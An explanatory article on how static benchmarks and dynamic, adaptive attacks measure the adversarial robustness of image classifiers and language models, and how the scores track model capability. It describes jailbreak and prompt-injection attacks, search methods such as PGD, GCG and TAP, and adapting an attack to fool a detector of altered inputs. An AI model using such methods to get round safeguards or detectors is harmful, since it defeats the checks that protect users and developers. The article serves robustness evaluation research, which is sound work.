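# Static and dynamic tests of adversarial robustness, and how each relates to model capability

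## What an adversarial robustness score measures

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps producing correct or acceptable outputs while someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. Researchers measure it by running the model on inputs that an attacker helped create and calculating the percentage of successes or failures. In a static test, the attacker finishes before the test begins, and every model is given the same list of hostile inputs. In a dynamic test, the attacker works on the model being tested, trying an input, looking at the output and trying again. The two kinds of test can give different results, sometimes even about whether newer and more capable models are becoming more robust.

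Most definitions of adversarial robustness come from research on image classifiers. Researchers have since turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make a model fail. In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees a panda, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence (OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, 2017).

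The pattern looks like noise but is calculated. The calculation is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε, raising pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. If the weights have average size m, the output shifts by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size has less effect because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same calculation to work, and it did work on several kinds of model. Good accuracy on noisy pictures is therefore weak evidence about accuracy under attack.

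Attackers of language models write text instead of changing pixels. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user whose plain request for dangerous instructions is refused might reword or disguise it until the model complies. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A user might ask an AI assistant to summarise an inbox in which one email contains a stranger's instruction to send private files elsewhere. The attack succeeds if the assistant follows that instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

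The change to the panda image is too small to alter the right answer. Text has no agreed standard for when an edit is too small to matter, so in both language cases the tester has to specify what the attacker may write, and a person or program has to decide whether the response counts as a failure.

### What has to be fixed before anyone can count

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, and is allowed to change or query. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model's internals. The attacker's aim determines which errors count as successful attacks. Any wrong label may count, or, for a malware detector, only labelling a malicious program as safe.

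Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. Some have the whole model, including its internals ("white-box" access), others see the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs, and others see only the finished text. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker at least knows how the defence works, as is standard in cryptography. Changing any part of the threat model changes what the score means, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing success rates across threat models at all.

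The attack budget is the part of the threat model that limits the attacker's queries, computation, time or size of change to the input. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists computational effort and limits on the change among the things that define an attacker. For images, the budget is usually a maximum distance between the original and the altered image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range on sets of small pictures. Attacks on language models mainly use queries and computing time, and can need a lot of both. One standard algorithm makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

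The right budget depends on what the tester wants to know. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call it secure if a cluster of processors could overcome it in a day. That seems right for deciding whether failures exist. A company that mostly expects casual misuse may also care how much effort it takes to find each failure, and a low-budget test provides evidence about that.

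The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack has succeeded. For an image classifier the job is trivial, since the label matches or it does not. For a language model it is a source of error in its own right. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how the error feeds through. Let α be the true share of successful attacks, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and u the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate a tester should expect to measure is

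tα + u(1 − α).

In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Its mistakes lean towards false alarms on the first system, which gives an expected measured rate of 60%, and towards missed successes on the second, which gives 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, although the two are equally vulnerable.

Judges in real use may be much worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the responses of four language models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges agreed with the humans only slightly more often than chance. These were hard cases, because another automated judge had already flagged every response as harmful. The same judges would presumably do better over all responses, most of which are plain refusals, but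 only the flagged responses count as successes in an attack success rate.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it normally counts goals rather than individual attacks, and a tester may allow many attempts at each goal. The number of attempts can greatly affect the score. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

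They also tried it on a real model, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent the model 160 requests with no jailbreak added, sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output very random, and counted a request as a success if any response passed the judge. The success rate was 83%. The earlier study that supplied the requests had reported 31%, using one response per request and a different judge. Most of the increase probably comes from the extra attempts and the randomness.

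Robust accuracy is the share of cases that a model still answers correctly under attack. For a classifier, a correct answer is the right label. In a safety test, it means refusing the harmful request or staying on the user's task.

### The two scores as formulas

Let f be the model and x₁, …, xₙ the cases. Let c(f, x) be 1 if f's output on input x is correct and 0 otherwise.

For a static test, somebody fixes one adversarial input zᵢ for each case in advance. The score is the plain average:

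S(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ c(f, zᵢ)

For a dynamic test, let A be the set of attacks that the threat model and budget allow, and let a(xᵢ) be the input that attack a makes out of case i. The score is the average of the worst outcomes:

D(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ min { c(f, a(xᵢ)) : a ∈ A }

The minimum is taken separately for each case, and since c is either 0 or 1, a single successful attack gives the case a score of 0. For image classifiers, the overall score is robust accuracy as Croce and colleagues define it, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change.

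Averaging over randomly chosen inputs misses rare failures, although it would take far less effort. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

### Why an imperfect search flatters the model

In each case, the worst outcome over all allowed attacks is no better than the outcome under any particular one. The same is therefore true of the average, so D(f) can never exceed the model's score under any single attack in A. For the same reason, D(f) ≤ S(f) if the static test's fixed inputs belong to the same cases and the threat model allows them. If the two tests use different cases, or the fixed inputs break the dynamic test's rules, either score may be higher.

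A made-up example with five cases and three attacks shows the size of gap that can arise.

| Case | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst of A and B | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
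| 5 | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Score | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The model withstands each of the three attacks on at least 60% of cases, but it withstands all three on only 20%, because the attacks succeed on different cases. A tester who reports only the average under the strongest attack misses this. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each case, then averaging.

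Now suppose that the rules allow all three attacks but the tester never thinks of C. The measured score is 40% and the true one is 20%. Adding attacks to the search can lower the score but cannot raise it. Since a real search covers only part of what the rules allow, the measured score is an upper bound on true robustness, and the tester cannot tell from the 40% alone whether the true score is 40%, 20% or zero. Computing the true score exactly is, in general, intractable even for very small neural networks. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a related inequality for language models that return a decision rather than free text. Under stated assumptions and with enough cases, one minus the attack success rate is at least the model's robustness to small changes in its input.

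The gap between measured and true robustness has been very wide in practice. One defence for image classifiers scored 75% under its original kind of evaluation, but Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reduced its score to 0% with a stronger search. They call the gap "obscurity", because the defence had only made its failures harder for the original attack to find. Mathematical proofs can instead give a lower bound on robustness, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of their ranking because that bound is often far below the true robustness.

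All of this assumes that the judge is correct. When the judge misses a successful attack, the measured score rises further above the true value, so it is still an upper bound. False alarms, where the judge counts a failed attack as a success, lower the score and can push it below the true value. A long search produces more false alarms because the judge can be wrong about each extra response. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on sampling very many responses had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

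### Robustness and ability in one number

There is a further complication, and it would remain with a perfect judge and a complete search. Both formulas give credit only for correct outputs, and a model can produce a wrong one because an attack worked or because it could not do the task in the first place. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, deal with this by computing the attack success rate only over cases that the model gets right before the attack. If leaving the input alone counts as one of the allowed attacks, the quantities fit together exactly:

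robust accuracy = accuracy without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

If an older model is right on 60% of cases without an attack, a newer one is right on 90%, and attacks overturn half of each model's correct answers, then robust accuracy is 30% for the older model and 45% for the newer. The newer model's score is 50% higher, even though attacks overturn the same share of correct answers in both models.

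Differences in starting accuracy are common in real comparisons, though usually smaller. Howe and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and in one model family, accuracy before any attack was 86.1% for the smallest model and 95.5% for the largest. Their filter removes the failures that no attacker caused, but it also means that each model is tested on a somewhat different set of cases. Published scores often come without the accuracy figure needed to make even this correction, so a newer model that scores better may be harder to attack or may only be better at the task.

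## How test sets differ in their dependence on the model tested

How much a robustness test measures general ability instead depends partly on where its hostile inputs come from. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ran eight robustness tests on dozens of models and concluded that static benchmarks may be more likely than dynamic attacks to make general ability look like a gain in safety. Its clearest contrast is between ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of photographs, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a search for hostile images that the tester runs anew on each model. The paper treats GCG, an attack on language models, as the counterpart of PGD. However, its GCG prompts came from HarmBench, an earlier project that had already optimised them against four particular models. Every model received the same prompts, so the GCG test was static even though a search had produced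 its inputs.

A five-level scale describes such cases better than two labels do. It orders tests by how closely the attack fits the model being tested. The reference model is the one whose failures the test's builders used to make the inputs.

| Level | Source of the inputs | Reference model | Who pays for the attack | What another team can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural or hand-written inputs that an older model got wrong | The older model | The builders, once | The whole test, if the inputs are public |
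| 2 | Ordinary inputs altered by optimisation against older models | The older models | The builders, once | The whole test, if the inputs are public |
| 3 | Jailbreaks developed on some chat models and transferred to others | The chat models attacked first | The builders, once | The whole test, if the prompts are public |
| 4 | A standard search, run afresh on each model | None, since the search uses the tested model | Every tester, for every model | The procedure, given access to the same model |
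| 5 | An attack redesigned for the defence it faces | None, since the attack uses the tested system | Every tester, in skilled work as well as computing | The code, but not the ingenuity of human attackers |

The only sharp break is between levels 3 and 4, where static tests give way to dynamic ones.

### Level 1: inputs that an older model got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from ordinary photographs. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of animal and object from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran them through two versions of the image classifier ResNet-50. They threw out every picture that either version recognised in any of ten crops, and every picture for which either version gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. A second filter kept at most 15 pictures of each confusion, such as a Persian cat taken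 for a lynx. Graduate students then picked clear pictures with a single subject. For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 pictures, of which the ResNet-50 filter left 8,925 and the second filter left 1,452. The students chose 80 of these. The finished set has 7,500 images, and nobody altered their content to fool a model.

The two ResNet-50s fail on these images by construction, so the failures of other classifiers are more informative. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2% right, while the team estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%.

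*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built the ANLI test sets from inputs written by paid crowd workers. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A worker received a passage and one of those three labels, wrote a statement to fit the label, and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other workers checked the statements that had fooled the model, and only confirmed failures went into the test sets. As the model improved, the average time to find a confirmed failure rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, and the team raised the pay accordingly.

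The target in round 1 was BERT-Large, a language model from 2018. In rounds 2 and 3 it was a group of RoBERTa models, which are stronger relatives of BERT. Nie and colleagues also scored a BERT and a RoBERTa that had both learned the task from the same two standard datasets:

| Model | Ordinary test (MNLI) | Round 1, aimed at BERT | Round 2, aimed at RoBERTa | Round 3, aimed at RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
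| BERT | 86.7% | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on the ordinary test and much higher on round 1, but lower on rounds 2 and 3, which were aimed at RoBERTa's own family. Which model appears more robust therefore depends on the round used. The reference model does not explain everything, because both models score below the roughly 33% expected from guessing on rounds 2 and 3, so they share many weaknesses.

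### Level 2: inputs altered by optimisation against older models

AdvGLUE starts from sentences that models usually handle well. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, took these sentences from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and applied 14 kinds of attack. In a typical word-level attack, a program finds the words that most affect a model's answer and replaces them with typos or synonyms until the answer changes. The program needs a model to attack, and Wang and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. They kept an altered sentence only if all three models got it wrong, and in word-level attacks only if the program had changed no more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining sentence, and at least four had to give it the same label as the original.

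These filters removed about 90% of the candidates. One synonym-swapping attack fooled the reference models on 95% of film-review sentences, but its success rate fell to 9% when Wang and colleagues counted just the sentences that passed every filter. Without the human check, a benchmark would count many answers as model errors when the attack had changed the sentence's meaning or made it ambiguous.

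AdvGLUE is not purely a level 2 test. Of its 4,978 test items, 747 come from earlier hand-written or template-based collections, including 193 from ANLI. The test items are hidden, so a team that wants a score has to upload its model to a server. This makes it harder to train on the answers but also prevents outsiders from inspecting the failures.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, produced a successor called AdvGLUE++, which reused five of the word-level attacks but ran them on newer reference models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, all descended from Meta's LLaMA. The attacks had to change slightly because these models generate text, whereas BERT-like models have a final layer that scores the possible labels. The modified attacks used the probability of each label as the next piece of text.

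GPT-4 answered 78% of AdvGLUE correctly, but between 56% and 63% of AdvGLUE++, depending on the reference model. GPT-3.5 fell from 67% to between 49% and 60%. Neither model had changed, so their apparent robustness depended on who built the test and what they used to build it. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the newer reference models, because AdvGLUE also contains sentence-level and hand-written items, and any garbled sentences left in a set will lower every model's score.

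### Level 3: transferred jailbreaks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared 18 attacks on 33 models, using a common list of 510 harmful requests and a common judge. For some attacks they repeated the search on every model. For others they prepared the prompts once and sent the same ones to all of them. Ren and colleagues took their three jailbreak tests from this second group:

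- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a string of tokens to a request and adjusts it piece by piece, so that the model becomes more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The transfer version tunes one string on many requests and four models at once. The models are Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, each in a 7-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter size.
- TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) uses one language model to write attacks on another. A judge scores the attempts, and the attacking model drops the weak ones and develops the rest. In the transfer version, GPT-4 was both the target and the judge, and a model called Mixtral 8x7B wrote the attacks.
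- The human jailbreaks are templates that people wrote and shared online, into which the tester inserts each request. They have no single reference model, because their writers were trying to get past whatever chatbots were available.

Jailbreak sets of this kind and AdvGLUE++ both consist of transferred attacks, and the difference between levels 2 and 3 is one of degree. The HarmBench sets are higher on the scale because their reference models, like most of the models being tested, are chat models that already refuse some requests, and because GCG's transfer version looks for a string that works on several reference models at once.

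Even so, the same prompts can fit one model much better than another. Mazeika and colleagues tuned the GCG string on four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, which Ren and colleagues later scored. The "transferred" prompts are therefore a direct attack on Llama 2, built using its own internals, while for a Qwen model on the same list they are prompts built to attack other models. If Llama 2 does worse on them, it may be less robust, or it may have faced a better-fitted attack. The level therefore depends on both the test and the model, and a ranking that mixes reference models with other models does not test them all under quite the same conditions.

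### Level 4: a standard search on each model

PGD is the usual search for image classifiers. Let x be the original image and y its correct label. Let J be the model's cost, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. The search starts from x₀ = x and repeats one step:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)) )

The gradient ∇J measures how fast the cost changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so nearly every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount α. Clip, the "projection" in the method's name, then returns any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range.

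Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The search can move it between 92 and 108. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps, and clipping cancels the fifth. If the gradient then changes direction because the other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the pixel to 106. The panda attack took a single step of full size ε. Taking many small steps works better because the search recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can follow a curved cost function.

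Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) call this update the "basic iterative method" in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* and credit it to earlier work. They also give a version that limits the overall distance between the two images instead of the change to each pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses a search of this general kind to replace the training images with adversarial versions, and trains the network on those. Ren and colleagues used PGD, with ε = 8/255, to test 63 adversarially trained image models.

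A tester can also run GCG or TAP, both outlined above, directly on the model under test, and the prompts will differ each time. GCG requires gradients, so only someone with the model's weights can use it, while TAP requires only the model's replies.

The search must now be repeated for every new model. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a processor common in AI research. At that rate, producing one case for each of HarmBench's 400 text-only requests would take about five and a half days on one processor. Running a transferred set takes only as long as the model takes to answer.

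"Standard" also leaves some room for choice. Several attacks in HarmBench originally relied on closed commercial models to write or score the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues replaced these with Mixtral 8x7B to save money, and acknowledge that this can weaken the attacks. Two teams that report TAP results may therefore have used attackers of quite different strength. Even with identical code, a team can repeat the test exactly only if it still has the same version of the target model, and a company can change a closed model without telling anyone.

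### Level 5: attacks adapted to the defence

The same paper by Metzen and colleagues contains a simple example of adaptation. They attached a small detector network to an image classifier and trained it to flag altered images. Whenever an attack aimed only at the classifier pushed its accuracy below 30%, the detector told altered from unaltered images more than 80% of the time.

They then gave the attacker access to the detector and changed what the search was trying to increase. Instead of the classifier's cost alone, it now pursued

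(1 − σ) · J(classifier) + σ · J(detector)

where σ sets how much effort goes into fooling the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than a coin toss while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Apart from a smaller step size, the search procedure was the one described above. The detector had seemed strong because nobody had aimed at it. Metzen and colleagues then retrained it against attackers of the new kind, after which it was right more than 70% of the time at every σ they tried.

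Language-model defences seldom have such a convenient formula. Nasr and colleagues instead describe a general loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the best and updates how it proposes more. For each defence, they chose the version they thought most likely to succeed. In one version, a language model writes the prompts and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights using the scores, so that it specialises in attacking that one defence. In another, the attackers are people, and more than 500 took part in an online competition. These kinds of attack broke most of the 12 defences in the study, many of which had attack success rates near zero in earlier reports.

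Running GCG unchanged on a defended model does not count as adaptation in this sense, however much computing it uses. Mazeika and colleagues made the same distinction in designing HarmBench. They excluded filters and other safeguards external to the model from their main comparison, because a fair test would need an attack tailored to each one.

Tailoring makes the results harder to compare. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Human attackers also vary in skill, and a second competition would draw different people. Another team can replay the successful prompts on a new model, but that would be a level 3 test.

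### Three meanings of "dynamic"

In Metzen and colleagues' paper, a "dynamic adversary" has access to the detector and can adapt to it, which corresponds to level 5. Their "static adversary" has access only to the classifier, but it still computes each altered image anew from that classifier's gradients, so most later writers would call this a dynamic attack too.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) uses "dynamic" for a dataset that people keep renewing. The paper describes an online platform, also called Dynabench, where people try to fool current models on tasks such as detecting hate speech, and others check that the model was wrong. After each round, researchers can train a stronger model on the results and propose it as the next target. The platform's inference task began with ANLI's three rounds. For the fourth, the organisers targeted two models with different architectures,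 partly because a set built against one model can be too specific to that model.

Dynabench can score a new model in two ways. The model can answer the items from finished rounds, which is a static test, or become the target of a new round, which is a dynamic one. Kiela and colleagues propose the error rate in live use as a measure of progress, but that rate also depends on the people writing the items and the material they work from. In ANLI, it rose from 8.1% in round 2 to 8.6% in round 3, although the target model was stronger. The passages had become more varied, and on Wikipedia passages alone the rate fell to 6.9%.

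*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) separates the effect of collecting new data from the effect of updating the model. Crowd workers wrote 550 statements in each of 20 rounds, under three conditions: with no model to fool, with a fixed model, and with a model that the researchers kept updating. The rate at which workers fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant, while the rate for the updated model fell. Twenty rounds evidently did not exhaust the fixed model's failures, so a test set built from such failures is only a sample of them.

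The third meaning, a search against each model under test, separates levels 4 and 5 from the rest. Ren and colleagues use this meaning when they call PGD dynamic.

### Frozen and refreshed sets

ANLI's writers attacked a live model and changed their approach after each reply, but a model released later receives only the statements kept from those attacks, so ANLI does not belong near the top of the scale. While people were attacking BERT in round 1, about 18% of the statements they wrote were confirmed failures. BERT fails on 100% of the frozen test set from that round because the builders kept only its failures, so only the 18% figure describes how easily people could fool it.

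Jailbreak collections can go through the same change. The Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* describes Agent Red-Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The two organisations collected attacks from a large competition and selected those that work reliably across leading models. Competitors had adapted these attacks to the models they were attacking, but for any later model they are transferred attacks.

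A private set that draws on new competitions is harder to place. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had published safety results for 78 model releases as of early December 2026. The company gets its attacks from public competitions. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. When Gray Swan runs a new release on an existing benchmark, nobody is searching for attacks on that release, so the test is static and sits at level 3 even though its items are private.

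Adding new attacks to such a test set makes it a closer match for current models, because the new attacks were developed against newer models. It also makes scores from different dates harder to compare. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, for example, has reached version 2.0. If a model scores worse on a new version than an older model did on the previous one, it may only have faced stronger attacks. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the benchmark version and whether the model was a target in the competitions that supplied the attacks.

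The competitions themselves are dynamic tests at level 5, since people adjust their attacks to the replies they get. However, the models are anonymous, so participants know less than the attacker Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, who knows how the defence works. The number of attempts also depends on who takes part and what interests them, whereas in PGD or GCG the tester fixes the budget in advance.

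## Measuring how far a robustness benchmark tracks capability

Researchers can check whether a robustness test mostly measures general capability by running many models on it and seeing whether the most capable ones score best. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 for a wide range of safety benchmarks, including eight robustness tests.

Safetywashing, the term in their title, means misrepresenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety, whether or not anyone intends to. The term is modeled on "greenwashing" and predates the paper. In one of the paper's examples, Google DeepMind listed part of BBQ, a test of social bias, among the safety results for its Gemma models. The passages in that part give enough information to answer the questions, so it mostly tests reading comprehension, and the models' scores on it closely tracked their general capability. BBQ's creators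 had included it only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions.

### Turning twelve benchmarks into one score

The method needs one number for each model's general ability. Ren and colleagues started with a table B, in which Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on capability benchmark j. Their main table had 26 open-weight chat models and 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks included school mathematics, medical exam questions, common-sense reasoning and broad factual knowledge.

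They standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are the first principal component, PC₁. A model's capabilities score is its standardised results multiplied by these weights and added up:

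capabilities scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ · PC₁ⱼ

With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and two above on the second then scores 0.71 × (1 + 2), or about 2.1. With more benchmarks, those that correlate most strongly with the others get larger weights. A plain average would be simpler and would probably rank the models similarly, because the 12 benchmarks are so strongly correlated. Each contributes a twelfth of the total variance, about 8%, but the first component captured 70.8% of it.

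The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. They are meaningful only within this group, because adding or removing a model changes the averages and the weights. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used a simpler measure, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

They also compared scores on each safety benchmark with the amount of computation used to train the models. Where no published estimate existed, they multiplied the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by 6. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would have used an estimated 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. This comparison is a useful check because it does not depend on the choice of capability benchmarks.

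### A rank correlation worked by hand

The last step is to compare two rankings of the same models, one by capabilities score and one by safety score. Ren and colleagues first turned every safety score so that higher means safer, which for jailbreaks means using the share of attacks that fail. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give something near 0.

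Here are five invented models, with rank 1 for the lowest score:

| Model | Capabilities score (rank) | Fixed test (rank) | d² | Attacks resisted (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 (1) | 30% (1) | 0 | 70% (4) | 9 |
| B | −1.5 (2) | 45% (3) | 1 | 80% (5) | 9 |
| C | 0.5 (3) | 41% (2) | 1 | 40% (1) | 4 |
| D | 2.0 (4) | 60% (4) | 0 | 55% (2) | 4 |
| E | 3.0 (5) | 72% (5) | 0 | 60% (3) | 4 |
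| Sum | | | 2 | | 30 |

For five models, n(n² − 1) is 120, so the capabilities correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 for the fixed test and 1 − 180/120 = −0.5 for the attack. Five models are far too few to conclude that the fixed test measures ability or that more able models do worse against the attack. If the rankings were random, a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, would occur 45% of the time, and one of at least 0.9 would occur 8% of the time.

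### The adversarial results

Ren and colleagues print correlations as percentages, so 81.5% means a ρ of 0.815, not that capability explains 81.5% of the variation in benchmark scores. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Their own capability benchmarks had an average pairwise correlation of 67.5%. They call correlations below 40% low.

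| Test | Correlation with capability | Rough 95% interval | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 62% to 91% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 36% to 83% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 9% to 72% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | −31.4% | −63% to 8% | −15.2% |
| TAP | −42.8% | −70% to −5% | −22.5% |
| GCG | −28.4% | −60% to 12% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% | 97% to 99% | – |
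| PGD | −41.8% | −60% to −19% | – |

ANLI ranks chat models about as an ordinary capability benchmark does, and ImageNet-A ranks image classifiers almost exactly as ImageNet does. On the jailbreak sets and PGD, more capable models tend to score somewhat lower. Ren and colleagues base their conclusion about static and dynamic tests on this contrast, although their jailbreak sets were also fixed lists.

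AdvGLUE's capabilities correlation should be compared with GLUE's, because most AdvGLUE items are altered GLUE sentences. The correlation was already 61.7% on the same GLUE tasks without any attack. The alterations made the questions harder, but the ranking of models tracked capability as closely as before. The correlation was slightly lower on AdvGLUE++, but it varied widely between tasks, from 74.2% on judging whether two questions mean the same thing to 13.0% on judging whether a sentence answers a question.

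Ren and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, a baseline that the main results leave out. The correlation with capability among chat models was −18.2%, so some of the negative relation was present without any attack. The correlation was much stronger among 27 base models, which have not been trained to behave as chat assistants, at −65.5% for plain requests and between −61.5% and −79.2% for the three jailbreak sets. Base models have little tendency to refuse, so the more capable ones are presumably better at producing the requested content. A negative correlation on a jailbreak test can therefore reflect skill at harmful tasks as well as weakness under attack.

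Three further adversarial tests appear only in the appendix. Their correlations with capability were 63.9% for misleading worked examples in the prompt, 16.1% for attempts to talk a model out of rules it has been given, and −18.6% for prompt injections.

### How precise the figures are

With 26 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlations for the human jailbreaks and GCG are weaker than that, so both are compatible with no relation. TAP's is strong enough, but TAP is one of three jailbreak tests on the same list of requests, and a standard correction for running three tests would raise the threshold to about 0.47. For training compute, with 21 models, the threshold is about 0.43, and none of the three correlations is close to it.

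The intervals in the table come from Fisher's approximation and are not in the paper. The approximation converts ρ with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. For GCG, ρ is −0.284, which converts to −0.292. With 26 models the margin is 0.409, so the range is −0.701 to 0.117, which converts back to −0.60 to 0.12. More capable chat models might therefore have been considerably easier to jailbreak with these prompts, or very slightly harder.

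Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The formula treats the models as independent, but the 26 models came from eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Models from one developer tend to share training data and safety training. The appendix also lists the 26 models but not how many were run on each test, and any missing results would widen the ranges further.

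The difference between the two groups of language tests is more certain, because the intervals for ANLI and AdvGLUE lie entirely above those for all three jailbreak sets. The 2024 data therefore support the claim that ANLI and AdvGLUE track capability much more closely than the jailbreak sets do. They only weakly support the stronger claim that capable chat models are easier to jailbreak.

The image results look more precise because the groups are larger, but the two tests were run on different models. Ren and colleagues ran ImageNet-A on 63 ordinary classifiers and PGD on a separate group of adversarially trained ones. (The text gives 63 for this second group, and the appendix lists 64.) They had a good reason, since PGD at this budget reduces most ordinary classifiers to near-zero accuracy and leaves nothing to rank. However, 52 of the 64 are versions of four networks, most of them trained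 against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training usually raises robustness but somewhat lowers ordinary accuracy, and that alone could produce a negative correlation. The gap between 97.9% and −41.8% may come as much from the choice of models as from the difference between a fixed test and a search.

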